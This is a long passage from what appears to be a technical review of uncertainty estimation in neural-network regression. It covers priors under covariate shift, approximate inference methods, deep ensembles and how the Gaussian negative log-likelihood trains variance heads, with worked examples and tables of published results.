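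Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, derive this for a shift in any direction at right angles to the training data. Unlike in the line example, more data of the old kind never reduce the term. For a given input, its size depends entirely on the prior. A pixel of brightness 1 adds 0.01 if the prior variance is 0.01, and 1 if the prior variance is 1. People often choose the prior variance for convenience or tune it on familiar data, which contain no information about the pixel's weight.

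The same is nearly true of inputs that hardly vary. If a feature has a mean square of 0.0001 over 100 training points, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1, the posterior variance of its weight is 0.99. In the naval turbine data described earlier, the epistemic term's sensitivity to the constant air temperature and pressure was a useful warning, but the data could not have determined how strong that sensitivity was.

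### From linear models to deep networks

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the first part of this argument also holds for a deep network. The weight from an always-zero pixel to a first-layer unit is multiplied by zero for every training image, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. With a Gaussian prior, the result extends to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image, so the combination must be constant in every patch the filter covers. A corner that is always black is therefore harmless by itself, because the filter also covers patches that vary.

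The second part of the argument fails for deep networks. In the linear model, the new pixel doesn't affect the average prediction. But each hidden unit in a deep network passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a hidden unit receives only w·v, with v = 1 and w drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average input is zero, but its average output is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Later layers multiply that output by weights that the training data did determine, so the average prediction changes. For a regression output, Izmailov and colleagues prove that as v grows, the average prediction eventually changes in proportion to v, unless the contributions cancel.

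Regression therefore gets both a new error and a larger epistemic term, which may not be large enough to cover the error. For example, if 100 such hidden units all feed the output with weight 1, the shifts in their means add up to 40, but their independent random parts have a combined standard deviation of only 5.8, so the prediction moves by almost seven standard deviations. If the outgoing weights have mixed signs, most of the shift cancels and the spread is adequate, but exact inference does not determine which of these cases occurs.

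Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this error. It seeks the single most probable set of weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The weight from the dead pixel doesn't affect the fit to the training data, so weight decay shrinks it to zero and the network ignores the pixel.

### The experiments, all in classification

Izmailov and colleagues tested the consequences with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest available method to exact sampling for these networks. One result they build on comes from a 20-layer network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution on clean test images, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the MAP solution.

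They also trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits and then corrupted the test images in various ways:

| Test images | Accuracy, MAP | Accuracy, Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

Two further checks support their explanation. Along the directions in which the training images barely vary, the sampled first-layer weights had almost exactly the distribution of the prior. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to the test images along the 50 least variable directions, the Bayesian average got worse while the MAP solution barely changed. Noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally. Very small training sets leave the weights unconstrained along many directions, and with these the Bayesian average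 did worse than MAP even on uncorrupted images. With 50 training images, its accuracy was 53.4 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for MAP. With 1,000 images, the difference had disappeared.

The loss of accuracy here does not necessarily mean that the uncertainty is misleading. On corrupted photographs, the Bayesian average had better log-likelihood and calibration than the MAP solution on average, but it was much worse than a deep ensemble on both measures when the corruption was strong. Izmailov and colleagues reply that a model with good uncertainty estimates shouldn't be very uncertain about a picture that is still clearly recognisable, which is a fair point about noisy photographs.

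It is less fair as a general verdict, because the test favours networks that ignore what is new in the input. Noise in the corner of an image has no bearing on which digit it shows, but the temperature of the air entering a turbine may well affect how fast the compressor decays. A MAP network ignores both, and a single one has no epistemic term to indicate that the input is unfamiliar. When an input affects the target, the wide spread of an exact posterior is the better answer.

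None of these experiments involves regression. The result about the weights does not depend on the type of output, so the mechanism should carry over, but the size of the effect may not. A classifier only has to get the largest of ten scores right, while a regression network reports its mean directly. The cost of the sampling also kept the models small. (Deep ensembles and several other approximations avoid much of the damage because they stay close to MAP solutions.)

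### A prior that plays down unseen directions

Since the prior decides what happens in these directions, Izmailov and colleagues change it. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the covariance

αC + εI,

where C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs vary a lot, the weights are free to be large. In one where they never vary, the prior variance is only ε, and every sampled network nearly ignores it. The construction uses the training inputs but not the outputs.

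For a convolutional network on the digits, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, and under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent. It did little for brightness and fog, which add roughly a constant to the whole image. This changes a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights, so Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior that holds the sum near zero. The second prior greatly improved results under brightness and fog but not under Gaussian noise.

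EmpCov can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, ten pixels indicated the correct digit during training but not at test time. These pixels varied widely in the training images, so EmpCov did little to constrain their weights, and the fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent.

This prior also makes the epistemic term less useful as a warning of unfamiliar inputs. In a linear model with ε = 0.0001, a dead pixel that lights up to brightness 1 adds 0.0001 to the term, whereas a prior variance of 1 would have added 1. The prior assumes that the new direction is irrelevant, which steadies the average prediction but also weakens the warning. On the turbine data, it would largely remove the warning about temperature and pressure.

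### Priors that ask for uncertainty away from the data

Other methods go the opposite way and build in a demand for high uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, do this with artificial inputs. In each training step they take a batch of real inputs, add random noise to them, and penalise the network unless its distribution for the mean at the noisy inputs is close to a wide Gaussian. The loss has two parts:

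- the usual misfit to the real outputs at the real inputs;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the wide Gaussian and the network's distribution for the mean at the noisy inputs.

The method centres the wide Gaussian on the output of the unperturbed point, so the network still learns to predict sensibly nearby. In the Bayesian version, only the weights that produce the mean are random, and the variance head is a separate output. The penalty therefore acts on the epistemic term and not the aleatoric one. This is unusual, and it makes the method well suited to separating the two.

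The noisy inputs lie just outside the training data. Hafner and colleagues hypothesize that high uncertainty at this boundary will extend to everything beyond it. In a one-dimensional test, they generated a sloping sine curve with increasing noise and placed training points only in two bands. The new prior made the spread of predictions grow smoothly outside the bands, where a variational Bayesian network without it was overconfident. One dimension is the easiest case, because a point outside the data can only be to the left, to the right or in a gap.

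The flight delay task was harder, with eight input variables and 100,000 test flights that took place later than the training flights. The networks started with ten labelled flights and added ten at a time. Those with the noise-contrastive prior kept improving on the test set, while the others overfitted and their test log-likelihoods collapsed. The choice of noise mattered little within a broad range. The prior no longer helped when all 700,000 training flights were available. The variational network had the same log-likelihood with or without it, and a slightly larger error with it (24.71 minutes against 24.59). Hafner and colleagues explain that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when a large dataset resembles the test data.

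A Gaussian process states the demand more directly. It is a prior over functions, specified by a mean function and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where s² is the prior variance of the function at any point and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which values stay strongly related. Go back to the data of the line example and set s² = 4 and ℓ = 1. At x = 10 the epistemic term is 4.00 with 100 training points and still 4.00 with 10,000, whereas the straight-line model went from 1.01 to 0.0101. That looks like the desired behaviour, but the length scale produces it. With ℓ = 50 the same kernel treats x = 10 as close to the data, and the term is about 0.15 with 100 points and falls further as more arrive.

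Variational inference can train a neural network with such a prior by rewarding a good fit and subtracting the KL divergence between the network's distribution over functions and the prior, but this divergence is infinite for most Gaussian process priors. A network with a finite number of weights can represent only a small subset of all possible functions, while the Gaussian process spreads its probability over far more. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) uses a regularised divergence that stays finite by adding a small constant to both covariances, and estimates it from the function values at a random set of measurement points.

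*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) uses the Laplace approximation instead. During training, it penalises the network for departing from the Gaussian process prior at a set of context points. It then linearises the network around its final weights and computes a Gaussian posterior, much as in the formula for S. The prior can express smoothness or a known period, properties that are impractical to express as a distribution over individual weights.

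In both methods, the training penalty is computed only at the chosen points, so the prior may have no effect in regions without any. The linear approximation also can vary only in the directions its features provide, and FSP-Laplace assigns probability zero to the part of the Gaussian process outside those directions. Far from the data, the network's variance therefore rises only as far as its features allow, whereas a Gaussian process would return to its full variance.

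### A prior that depends on the test input

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* proposes *variational inference under distribution shift* (VIDS) and makes a good argument against distance-based methods. Extreme cases are easy for a classifier that has seen only cases close to the boundary between two classes, while cases near the boundary are hard for one that has seen only extreme cases. The new inputs are far from the training data in both situations, so distance alone does not separate them, and VIDS tries to learn which shifts do harm.

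VIDS lets the prior on the weights depend on the training inputs and on the new input x*:

p(θ | x₁, …, x_N, x*) ∝ exp( ∫ [ Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ, θ) + log p(y | x*, θ) ] dy ).

For continuous outputs, the integral runs over a chosen range of y. The stated aim is a prior that increases uncertainty at inputs far from the training data. In binary classification, the last term has a similar effect because it is largest when the two classes have equal probability at x*.

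For regression, the last term has the opposite effect and makes the posterior narrower. The method uses a Gaussian with variance 1 in this integral. If the range of y has width R and midpoint c, the last term equals −(R/2)(f(x*) − c)² plus a constant, where f(x*) is the predicted mean. An imaginary measurement at x* with output c and noise variance 1/R would contribute the same term. In a linear last layer, this changes the epistemic term at x* from v to v/(1 + Rv). With v = 1 and R = 10, it drops to 0.09, and the prediction moves towards the middle of the range.

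The wider bands that VIDS shows in its regression plots are therefore more likely to come from the rest of the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original data and keep its earlier layers as a fixed source of features.
2. Draw pairs of random samples from the training set, with replacement. Each pair forms a "synthetic environment" with a training part and a small test part.
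3. Feed the average features of the training part and the features of one test input into a second network, which returns a mean and a variance for each weight of the last layer.
4. Draw weights from that distribution, and score them by their fit to the training part and their closeness to the prior.
5. Improve the second network over all environments, with a penalty if its score varies much from one to another.
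6. For a real test input, run the second network once, draw several sets of last-layer weights and compare their predictions.

In the regression experiments, step 4 gives closeness to the prior a weight of only 0.005 or 0.01, which is another reason to doubt that the prior explains the results.

The samples in step 2 are deliberately small, because a small sample can differ from the full training set by chance and so imitate a shift. A theorem supports this idea for inputs divided into bins, provided that every bin in the test distribution also occurs in training. With enough samples of a suitable size, at least one probably comes close to the test distribution. But with ten bins and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound in the proof requires more than 10²² samples, while the experiments use 10 to 30 per training step. The bound is loose, but it gives no assurance for so few samples. The proof also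 leaves out any bins that occur in the test distribution but not in training, and those bins matter most here.

The regression test most relevant to this section uses 500 training inputs between 0 and 0.5 and 500 test inputs between 0 and 1. The true relation is y = x, and the noise grows with x. VIDS had a root-mean-square error of 0.068, while its three rivals, all designed to account for distance from the data, had errors of 0.081, 0.110 and 0.488. If the noise has standard deviation x/10, the interpretation that fits these figures, even the true line would have an error of about 0.058, so VIDS came close to the best possible error. The paper evaluates the predicted spread from plots and reports no coverage or log-likelihood for this task.

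The paper also split three real datasets, on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, into two clusters each by their inputs. It trained mostly on the more spread-out cluster and tested mostly on the compact one. VIDS had the lowest or a comparable error on all three datasets. Again, the paper reports only prediction error, and the comparison includes neither a deep ensemble nor an ordinary Bayesian network. The only calibration figure for a synthetic task comes from classification, with the middle of the input range missing from training. There, VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, against 0.018 for the best rival. VIDS may well predict better under moderate shifts, but these regression results do not show that its spread is the right size.

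### What someone must know beforehand

Each of these priors contains a guess about the shift. In the cell-counting task, for example, the training images might contain at most 150 cells and the test images up to 200.

| Prior | Choice made before the shift | With crowded cell images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on the weights | Prior variance | Sets the response to any pattern that is absent from training |
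| EmpCov | Unseen directions are irrelevant | Mutes new patterns, including overlaps that affect the count |
| Noise-contrastive | Type and size of the input noise | Pixel noise makes images grainy but adds no cells |
| Gaussian process | Kernel and context points | The kernel must place crowded images far from the others, and the context points should include some |
| VIDS | Test inputs resemble some of the training inputs | Resampling never produces an image with 180 cells |

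The problem becomes much easier when someone knows which inputs to expect. Jesson and colleagues use this in their work on medical treatments. They note that training a network to be uncertain on inputs from outside the data is usually impractical because there are too many to sample. But for a patient who received the treatment, the unfamiliar case is the same patient without it. They create these cases by flipping the treatment variable, and train the model to treat the unobserved outcome as unknown. They have no similar list of new kinds of patients, so for those they rely on the uncertainty in the weights.

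A laboratory that expects crowded samples can use unlabelled images of them as context points, without counting any cells. If it can count the cells in a few of these images, training on the counts will reduce the epistemic uncertainty, which no choice of prior can do.

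## How approximate inference changes the epistemic term

In practice, the samples come from approximations to the posterior. Most approximations are adequate near the training data, where the measurements largely determine the prediction. They differ greatly in gaps between clusters of training inputs and beyond the edges of the data, where a user under distribution shift relies on the epistemic term.

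### A network with three weights

A very small network shows most of these differences exactly. Let

f(x) = w₁·ReLU(x) + w₂·ReLU(−x) + b.

The first hidden unit is active to the right of zero and the second to the left. The data are one measurement at x = 1 and one at x = −1, both equal to 1 with noise variance 0.01. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1.

The measurements nearly fix the sums w₁ + b and w₂ + b. At x = 0 the prediction is b alone, and b can rise by half a unit without harming the fit if w₁ and w₂ both fall by half a unit. The exact posterior therefore leaves b uncertain and correlates it strongly with the other two weights. The table gives the variance of the predicted mean under several ways of producing samples. (The dropout row holds the weights at their most probable values, and the ensemble rows assume training until convergence.)

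| Source of the samples | At the data (x = ±1) | In the gap (x = 0) | Far away (x = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.010 | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| Laplace with all correlations | 0.010 | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble without weight decay, starting weights with standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
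| The same, with standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

### Mean-field variational inference and dropout

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of the others. It adjusts their means and variances to maximise

Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the product of these Gaussians and p is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit averaged over the samples, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Because each sample draws b independently of w₁ and w₂, any freedom in b spoils the fit at the two measurements, so the method cuts the variance of b from 0.34 to 0.005. No other choice of variances could produce a bulge in the gap. The variance is Var[b] at x = 0 and Var[b] + Var[w₁] at x = 1, which is never smaller.

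In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 50 hidden units on two separate stretches of a noisy sine wave. Mean-field variational inference gave error bars about as narrow in the gap as at the data, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much wider ones in the gap. Variational inference with a full covariance matrix also gave error bars that widened in the gap, but they were slightly too wide at the data.

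With Monte Carlo dropout, the samples differ only in which hidden units are off. If a unit adds an amount a to the prediction and is off with probability p, it contributes a²p(1 − p) to the variance. In the small network's gap, neither unit adds anything, so all the samples give the same prediction. The variance depends on the weights and the dropout rate, and more data need not reduce it. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites a result by Osband and colleagues that the variance does not fall as the dataset grows in a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay.

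### The proof about gaps

The same paper proves that these failures are unavoidable in fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input. The variance at any point on the line segment between two inputs is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those two inputs.

The mean-field bound covers fewer lines, only those that pass through the origin or cross, at right angles, a plane where one of the inputs is zero. At any point on the line that is closer to the origin (or to that plane) than both ends are, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends, so if both clusters have almost no uncertainty, there can be almost none at such points between them.

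The core of the argument is short. For fixed hidden-layer weights and independent output weights,

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ]·ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b],

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i. Each squared ReLU is convex, and so is any sum of them with non-negative coefficients. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so make room for a bulge. In the mean-field case the hidden-layer weights vary too, and the proof bounds their contribution separately. Both results apply to every distribution in the family, so a better optimiser or another prior cannot remove the restriction.

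Exact linear regression also has a convex variance, as in the straight-line example, so convexity alone does not show that an approximation is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the approximations with two references for the exact answer, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that the network becomes as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide. The two references gave almost identical results, with markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at the data. The approximation, rather than the network or its prior, therefore removes the uncertainty in the gap.

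A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units. One computes the desired mean, and the other computes the square root of the desired variance and feeds the output through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The network's output then has the desired mean and variance at every input, up to a small error, even though the weights are independent. A similar but more complicated construction works for dropout, provided that the inputs are not dropped. Both constructions control only the mean and variance at each input separately, and neither guarantees that training will find such weights.

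In the experiments, training did not find weights that gave the right variance in the gap between the clusters. Both methods often reported standard deviations there about ten times too small, and deeper networks did no better. Foong and colleagues also started the optimisation from weights that already gave the right variance in the gap, and continued training removed it, so the objective is at least partly the cause.

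The naval turbine data described earlier show the practical cost. Starting from five labelled records, each method chose 50 more by picking the one with the highest predictive variance each time. The figures are test errors on a scale where always predicting zero gives about 1:

| Method | Records chosen by variance | Records chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
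| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network kept sampling records from the outer clusters and never selected any from the clusters closest to the centre of the data, so choosing by variance was worse than choosing at random. With two hidden layers, choosing by variance still gave twice the error of random selection (0.46 against 0.23), and it stopped doing harm only with four. With exact inference, choosing by variance cut the error to about a third at every depth.

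### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation keeps the correlations. It computes the gradient g(x) of the network's output with respect to all the weights, at their trained values, and sets the covariance of the weights to

Σ = [ (1/σ²) Σₙ g(xₙ)g(xₙ)ᵀ + P ]⁻¹,

where σ² is the noise variance and P is a diagonal matrix of inverse prior variances. This is the linear-regression formula from the previous section with gradients as the features. The linearised version reports g(x)ᵀΣg(x) as the epistemic term. The sampled version draws sets of weights from the Gaussian and runs the original network with each.

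The sampled version is often much less accurate than the linearised version, even though it makes one fewer approximation. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, u·v, and the data require it to be 1. The weights u = v = 1 fit, and so does every other pair on the curve uv = 1. The Gaussian centred at u = v = 1 spreads along the straight tangent to this curve. If its variance along the tangent is 1, the sampled products average 0.5 instead of 1, with a variance of about 0.5, even though the data determine the output. The linearised version assumes that moving along the tangent leaves the output unchanged, which is approximately true for small steps.

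On the sine-wave task, the sampled version fitted so badly that its error bars would have filled the whole plot, whereas the linearised version was confident at the data and uncertain in the gap. Foong and colleagues then built a harder test from standard regression datasets by sorting the records by one input, training on the outer two thirds and testing on the middle third. (Unlike the gap tests on cell images, this is a pure covariate shift.)

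On two of the datasets, building energy use and the naval turbine, a single ordinary network scored dozens or hundreds of nats per prediction below the linearised Laplace approximation, and mean-field inference did about as badly. On three other datasets the single network was competitive, presumably because it happened to predict well across the gap. Only linearised Laplace did well on ordinary test sets without failing badly in the gaps. However, these networks had only 50 units per hidden layer, and the computation needed to invert the full matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. A common way to reduce this computation is to keep only the diagonal, but that discards the correlations and brings back the mean-field problem. In the small network, a diagonal Laplace approximation gives exactly the mean-field row of the table.

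### Langevin sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Each step of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics is

θ ← θ + (η/2)·∇[ log p(θ) + (N/B) Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) ] + ζ,

where the sum runs over a random batch of B of the N training points, η is the step size and ζ is Gaussian noise with variance η for each weight. With small steps and enough time, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Any correlation between weights is possible, so nothing rules out a bulge in a gap.

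Sampling can take too long. Suppose the small network has 1,000 measurements at each of its two inputs. The best-determined combination of weights then has a posterior variance of about 0.000003, and the step size η must be about that small or the steps overshoot. The combination that controls the prediction in the gap still has a variance of 1. A run of 10,000 steps moves so little in that direction that its samples have only about half a per cent of the true variance. The epistemic term at x = 0 comes out near 0.002 instead of 0.33, even though the fit at the data looks perfect.

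Preconditioned Langevin sampling gives each weight its own step size. This helps when weights have very different scales, but it helps less when the undetermined direction is a combination of several weights, as it is here. In a one-dimensional test by Yi and Bessa with training inputs from 0 to 10, the preconditioned sampler had an advantage outside that range, where the other methods' uncertainty estimates tended to stay low.

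Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves faster because it gives the weights a random momentum and follows the resulting trajectory for many gradient steps before recording a sample. A final accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulated trajectory. In the example with 2,000 measurements, it needs roughly a thousand gradient steps to cross the undetermined direction, while the Langevin sampler needs several hundred thousand. But every gradient uses the full dataset, and convergence is hard to check in large networks, so Foong and colleagues ran it only with one or two hidden layers. A chain that has not converged can also produce samples that are too spread out, because they do not yet fit the data.

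### Deep ensembles

Training a deep ensemble does not use the posterior. With weight decay, the loss of the small network has a single minimum and all the members reach it, so the epistemic term is zero everywhere. Without weight decay, training changes only the combinations of weights that affect the fit, and the combination that the data do not determine keeps its initial value. The members' disagreement in the gap then comes from their random initialization.

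*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) derives the general rule for linear models. If the initial weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance in directions absent from the data is (α/τ)² times the exact posterior variance. The two variances are equal in these directions when α = τ, but practitioners choose α to make training work. The paper concludes that ensemble disagreement tracks the optimisation rather than epistemic uncertainty.

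The loss of a deep network has many minima, and ensemble members that settle in different minima can represent different functions that fit the data about equally well. Disagreement between such functions does reflect a lack of knowledge. Variational and Laplace approximations usually describe the region around a single minimum. Gillis and Trappenberg rate full ensembles above them for this reason, in a survey mainly about classification. However, the linear result still shows that the disagreement has no guaranteed scale.

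### Variation from having drawn other data

Ensembles trained on the same data also omit the uncertainty that comes from having only one dataset. In the straight-line example, ten members that all fit a line to the same 100 points reach the same line, so the epistemic term is zero. But a new set of 100 measurements at the same inputs would have given a slightly different line. Over many such datasets, the fitted lines have a variance of (1 + x²)/100, which equals the epistemic term that Bayesian inference gave.

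Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, call this data variance. Procedural variance comes from the random start and the order of the data. If D is the dataset and γ stands for the random choices in training, then

Var[μ] = E_D[ Var_γ[μ | D] ] + Var_D[ E_γ[μ | D] ],

with procedural variance first and data variance second.

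One study built a reference from a known function with added noise. For inputs below 0.4, the function completes between seven and eight oscillations and the noise is low. Above 0.4, the function is smooth and the noise is higher. The study drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks from different starting points on each, so the variance across the 200 networks could be split into a part due to the dataset and a part due to the starting point. It then trained a ten-member ensemble and several other methods in the usual way, on one dataset at a time.

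For a real task, predicting the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips, they divided 1.2 million records into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each. The methods under test received only 1 per cent of the records. The table gives average epistemic terms:

| Method | Synthetic, 100 points | Synthetic, 500 points | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, data and procedural variance | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
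| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

The strongest support for the claim about ensembles comes from the taxi results. The reference variance consists of about 0.0096 procedural variance and 0.0033 data variance. The ensemble's variance of 0.0083 is close to the procedural part, and it was lower than the full reference variance for 70 to 80 per cent of the test trips.

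The synthetic results are less clear. Procedural variance was the larger part at almost every input, so an ensemble that captured all of it should have reported at least about half of 0.041, but the figure was 0.007. Leaving out data variance therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall. A difference in training might contribute, since all the reference networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data), while the settings for the ensembles were 50, 250 and 500.

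Bootstrapping did no better than the plain ensemble in these experiments, although it ought to help because it trains each member on a different random sample of the data (here 60 per cent of it). For the straight line, it would recover roughly the right variance. Jiménez and colleagues point out that resampling can only reuse existing data points, and that the method is approximate for small datasets.

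They also write that every method fell below the reference, but their own averages contradict this. On the synthetic task, the Laplace and Hamiltonian averages are far above it, as is the variational inference average with 100 points. The true function lies between −1 and 1, so a variance of 2 or 4 means that many samples do not fit, and these high values are not evidence of better inference. The Hamiltonian chains were short, with 200 samples, and the Laplace results came from the sampled version.

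The reference is also a poor standard for unfamiliar inputs, because every dataset in it comes from the same distribution and leaves the same regions empty. For the small network with weight decay, the prediction at x = 0 has a variance of only 0.002 across fresh sets of measurements at x = ±1. By that standard, the mean-field variance of 0.005 is too high, even though the exact posterior variance is 0.34. The experiment shows how much uncertainty ensembles miss where there are data, but they can miss much more in regions without data.

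### When better training or larger networks reduce disagreement

If disagreement comes from the training procedure, improving the procedure can leave the disagreement too small for the errors that remain. Yi and Bessa saw this in their simulated-material data. Their method trains the mean first, then the noise variance, and then keeps the noise fixed while training a Bayesian network or an ensemble. Ensembles trained this way had substantially better means and noise estimates than ensembles that learned both at once, but their epistemic terms were too small for their remaining errors. Yi and Bessa could check this because they knew the true means.

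Their explanation is that the final stage is a well-behaved optimisation problem, so the members converge to very similar solutions. They suggest that very large models might keep enough variety because they have so many weights, but experiments on network size indicate the opposite.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the width of image classifiers and the number of training images. They expected wider networks to disagree more, because more weights allow more ways to fit the same data. On handwritten digits, mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, fell as the networks grew, both for ten-member ensembles and for dropout. On colour photographs, it was lowest in large networks with little training data, where they expected it to be highest. In those networks, unfamiliar images received lower values than familiar ones, so the measure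 was worse than chance at telling them apart. Accuracy did not drop in the larger networks, so it did not reveal the problem.

With priors scaled to the width, as Foong and colleagues use them, the exact epistemic term of a very wide network approaches that of a Gaussian process. It levels off, so the expectation that it must keep rising was not quite right. A collapse towards zero where data are scarce is still a failure, because the Gaussian process still has epistemic uncertainty there.

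Averaging may be one reason the epistemic term shrinks. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) tests this in regression on a noisy sine curve, with ten sub-ensembles of 1 to 64 networks each. The epistemic term, computed from the disagreement between sub-ensembles, shrank as the sub-ensembles grew. This is expected, because the average of 64 independent networks has 1/64 of the variance of one. Larger sub-ensembles all approach the same average function, whether or not it is close to the true one.

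The paper suggests that a wide network behaves like such an average of smaller ones, and it finds a similar decline in digit classifiers as they get wider. The regression result therefore shows the effect of explicit averaging, while the evidence that width alone causes a collapse still comes from classification.

### What agreement between samples can show

Disagreement and agreement are not equally informative. For M samples with means μₘ, average μ̄ and a true value f,

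(1/M) Σ (μₘ − f)² = (μ̄ − f)² + epistemic term.

The four means 1, 3, 5 and 3 in the earlier table give an epistemic term of 2.0. The samples therefore have an average squared error of at least 2.0 whatever the true value is, although the average of their means may be exactly right. Agreement between samples does not guarantee a small error, as the third input in that table showed.

Agreement between samples shows that the prediction is insensitive to whatever varied between them. For dropout, that is the choice of active units, and for a deep ensemble, it is the random initialization and the order of the data. To test whether the prediction depends on the training data drawn, the prior or the architecture, one has to vary those as well.

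It is useful to vary the scale of the starting weights in an ensemble. In the small network without weight decay, doubling this scale quadruples the epistemic term in the gap and leaves the fit unchanged. If a real ensemble responds similarly at an unfamiliar input, its epistemic term there mostly reflects the chosen scale. Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several methods together and treating each epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. Treating the estimate as a lower bound is sensible for ensembles, but their Laplace and Hamiltonian results show that a poorly fitted sampler can greatly overstate the reducible uncertainty.

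## How the predicted variance is learned and how it extrapolates

The aleatoric term is an average of predicted variances, so it can be no better than the variance head that produces them. The training data don't include the true variances. A set of cell images, for example, has only one count per image, which doesn't show how much that count could have varied. The head has to learn the noise level from the distances between the observed counts and the predicted means, so errors in the mean cause errors in the variance. Under the usual loss, the predicted variance also affects the mean, because it determines how much weight each data point gets when the mean is fitted.

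### The loss and its two gradients

The usual loss is the negative Gaussian log-likelihood without its constant:

L = Σₙ [ (yₙ − μ(xₙ))² / (2σ²(xₙ)) + ½ log σ²(xₙ) ].

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call this the de facto standard and credit it to Nix and Weigend (1994), among others. The first part penalises errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. The second part penalises large variances, so predicting high noise everywhere is costly. For a single data point the gradients are

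∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²,

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

The second gradient is zero when the predicted variance equals the squared error. Over many outputs at the same input, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, which is the true noise variance if the predicted mean is correct. Training may not reach this minimum. The table shows both gradients for an error of 2.

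| Predicted variance | Pull on the mean | Gradient for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | −30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Suppose a network trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood has a prediction error of 2. At a predicted variance of 0.25, the loss has a large gradient for the mean and an even larger one for the variance, which training therefore increases. When the variance reaches 4, the squared error, its gradient is zero and the gradient for the mean is a sixteenth of what it was. At a variance of 100, both gradients are close to zero. Having the network output log σ² instead of σ² fixes this for the variance but not for the mean. The gradient for log σ² is ½(1 − (y − μ)²/σ²), or 0.48 at a variance of 100, so an inflated variance comes down quickly. The gradient for the mean still has a magnitude of only 0.02 at that variance, so the mean learns slowly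 until the variance falls.

### Hard regions written off as noise

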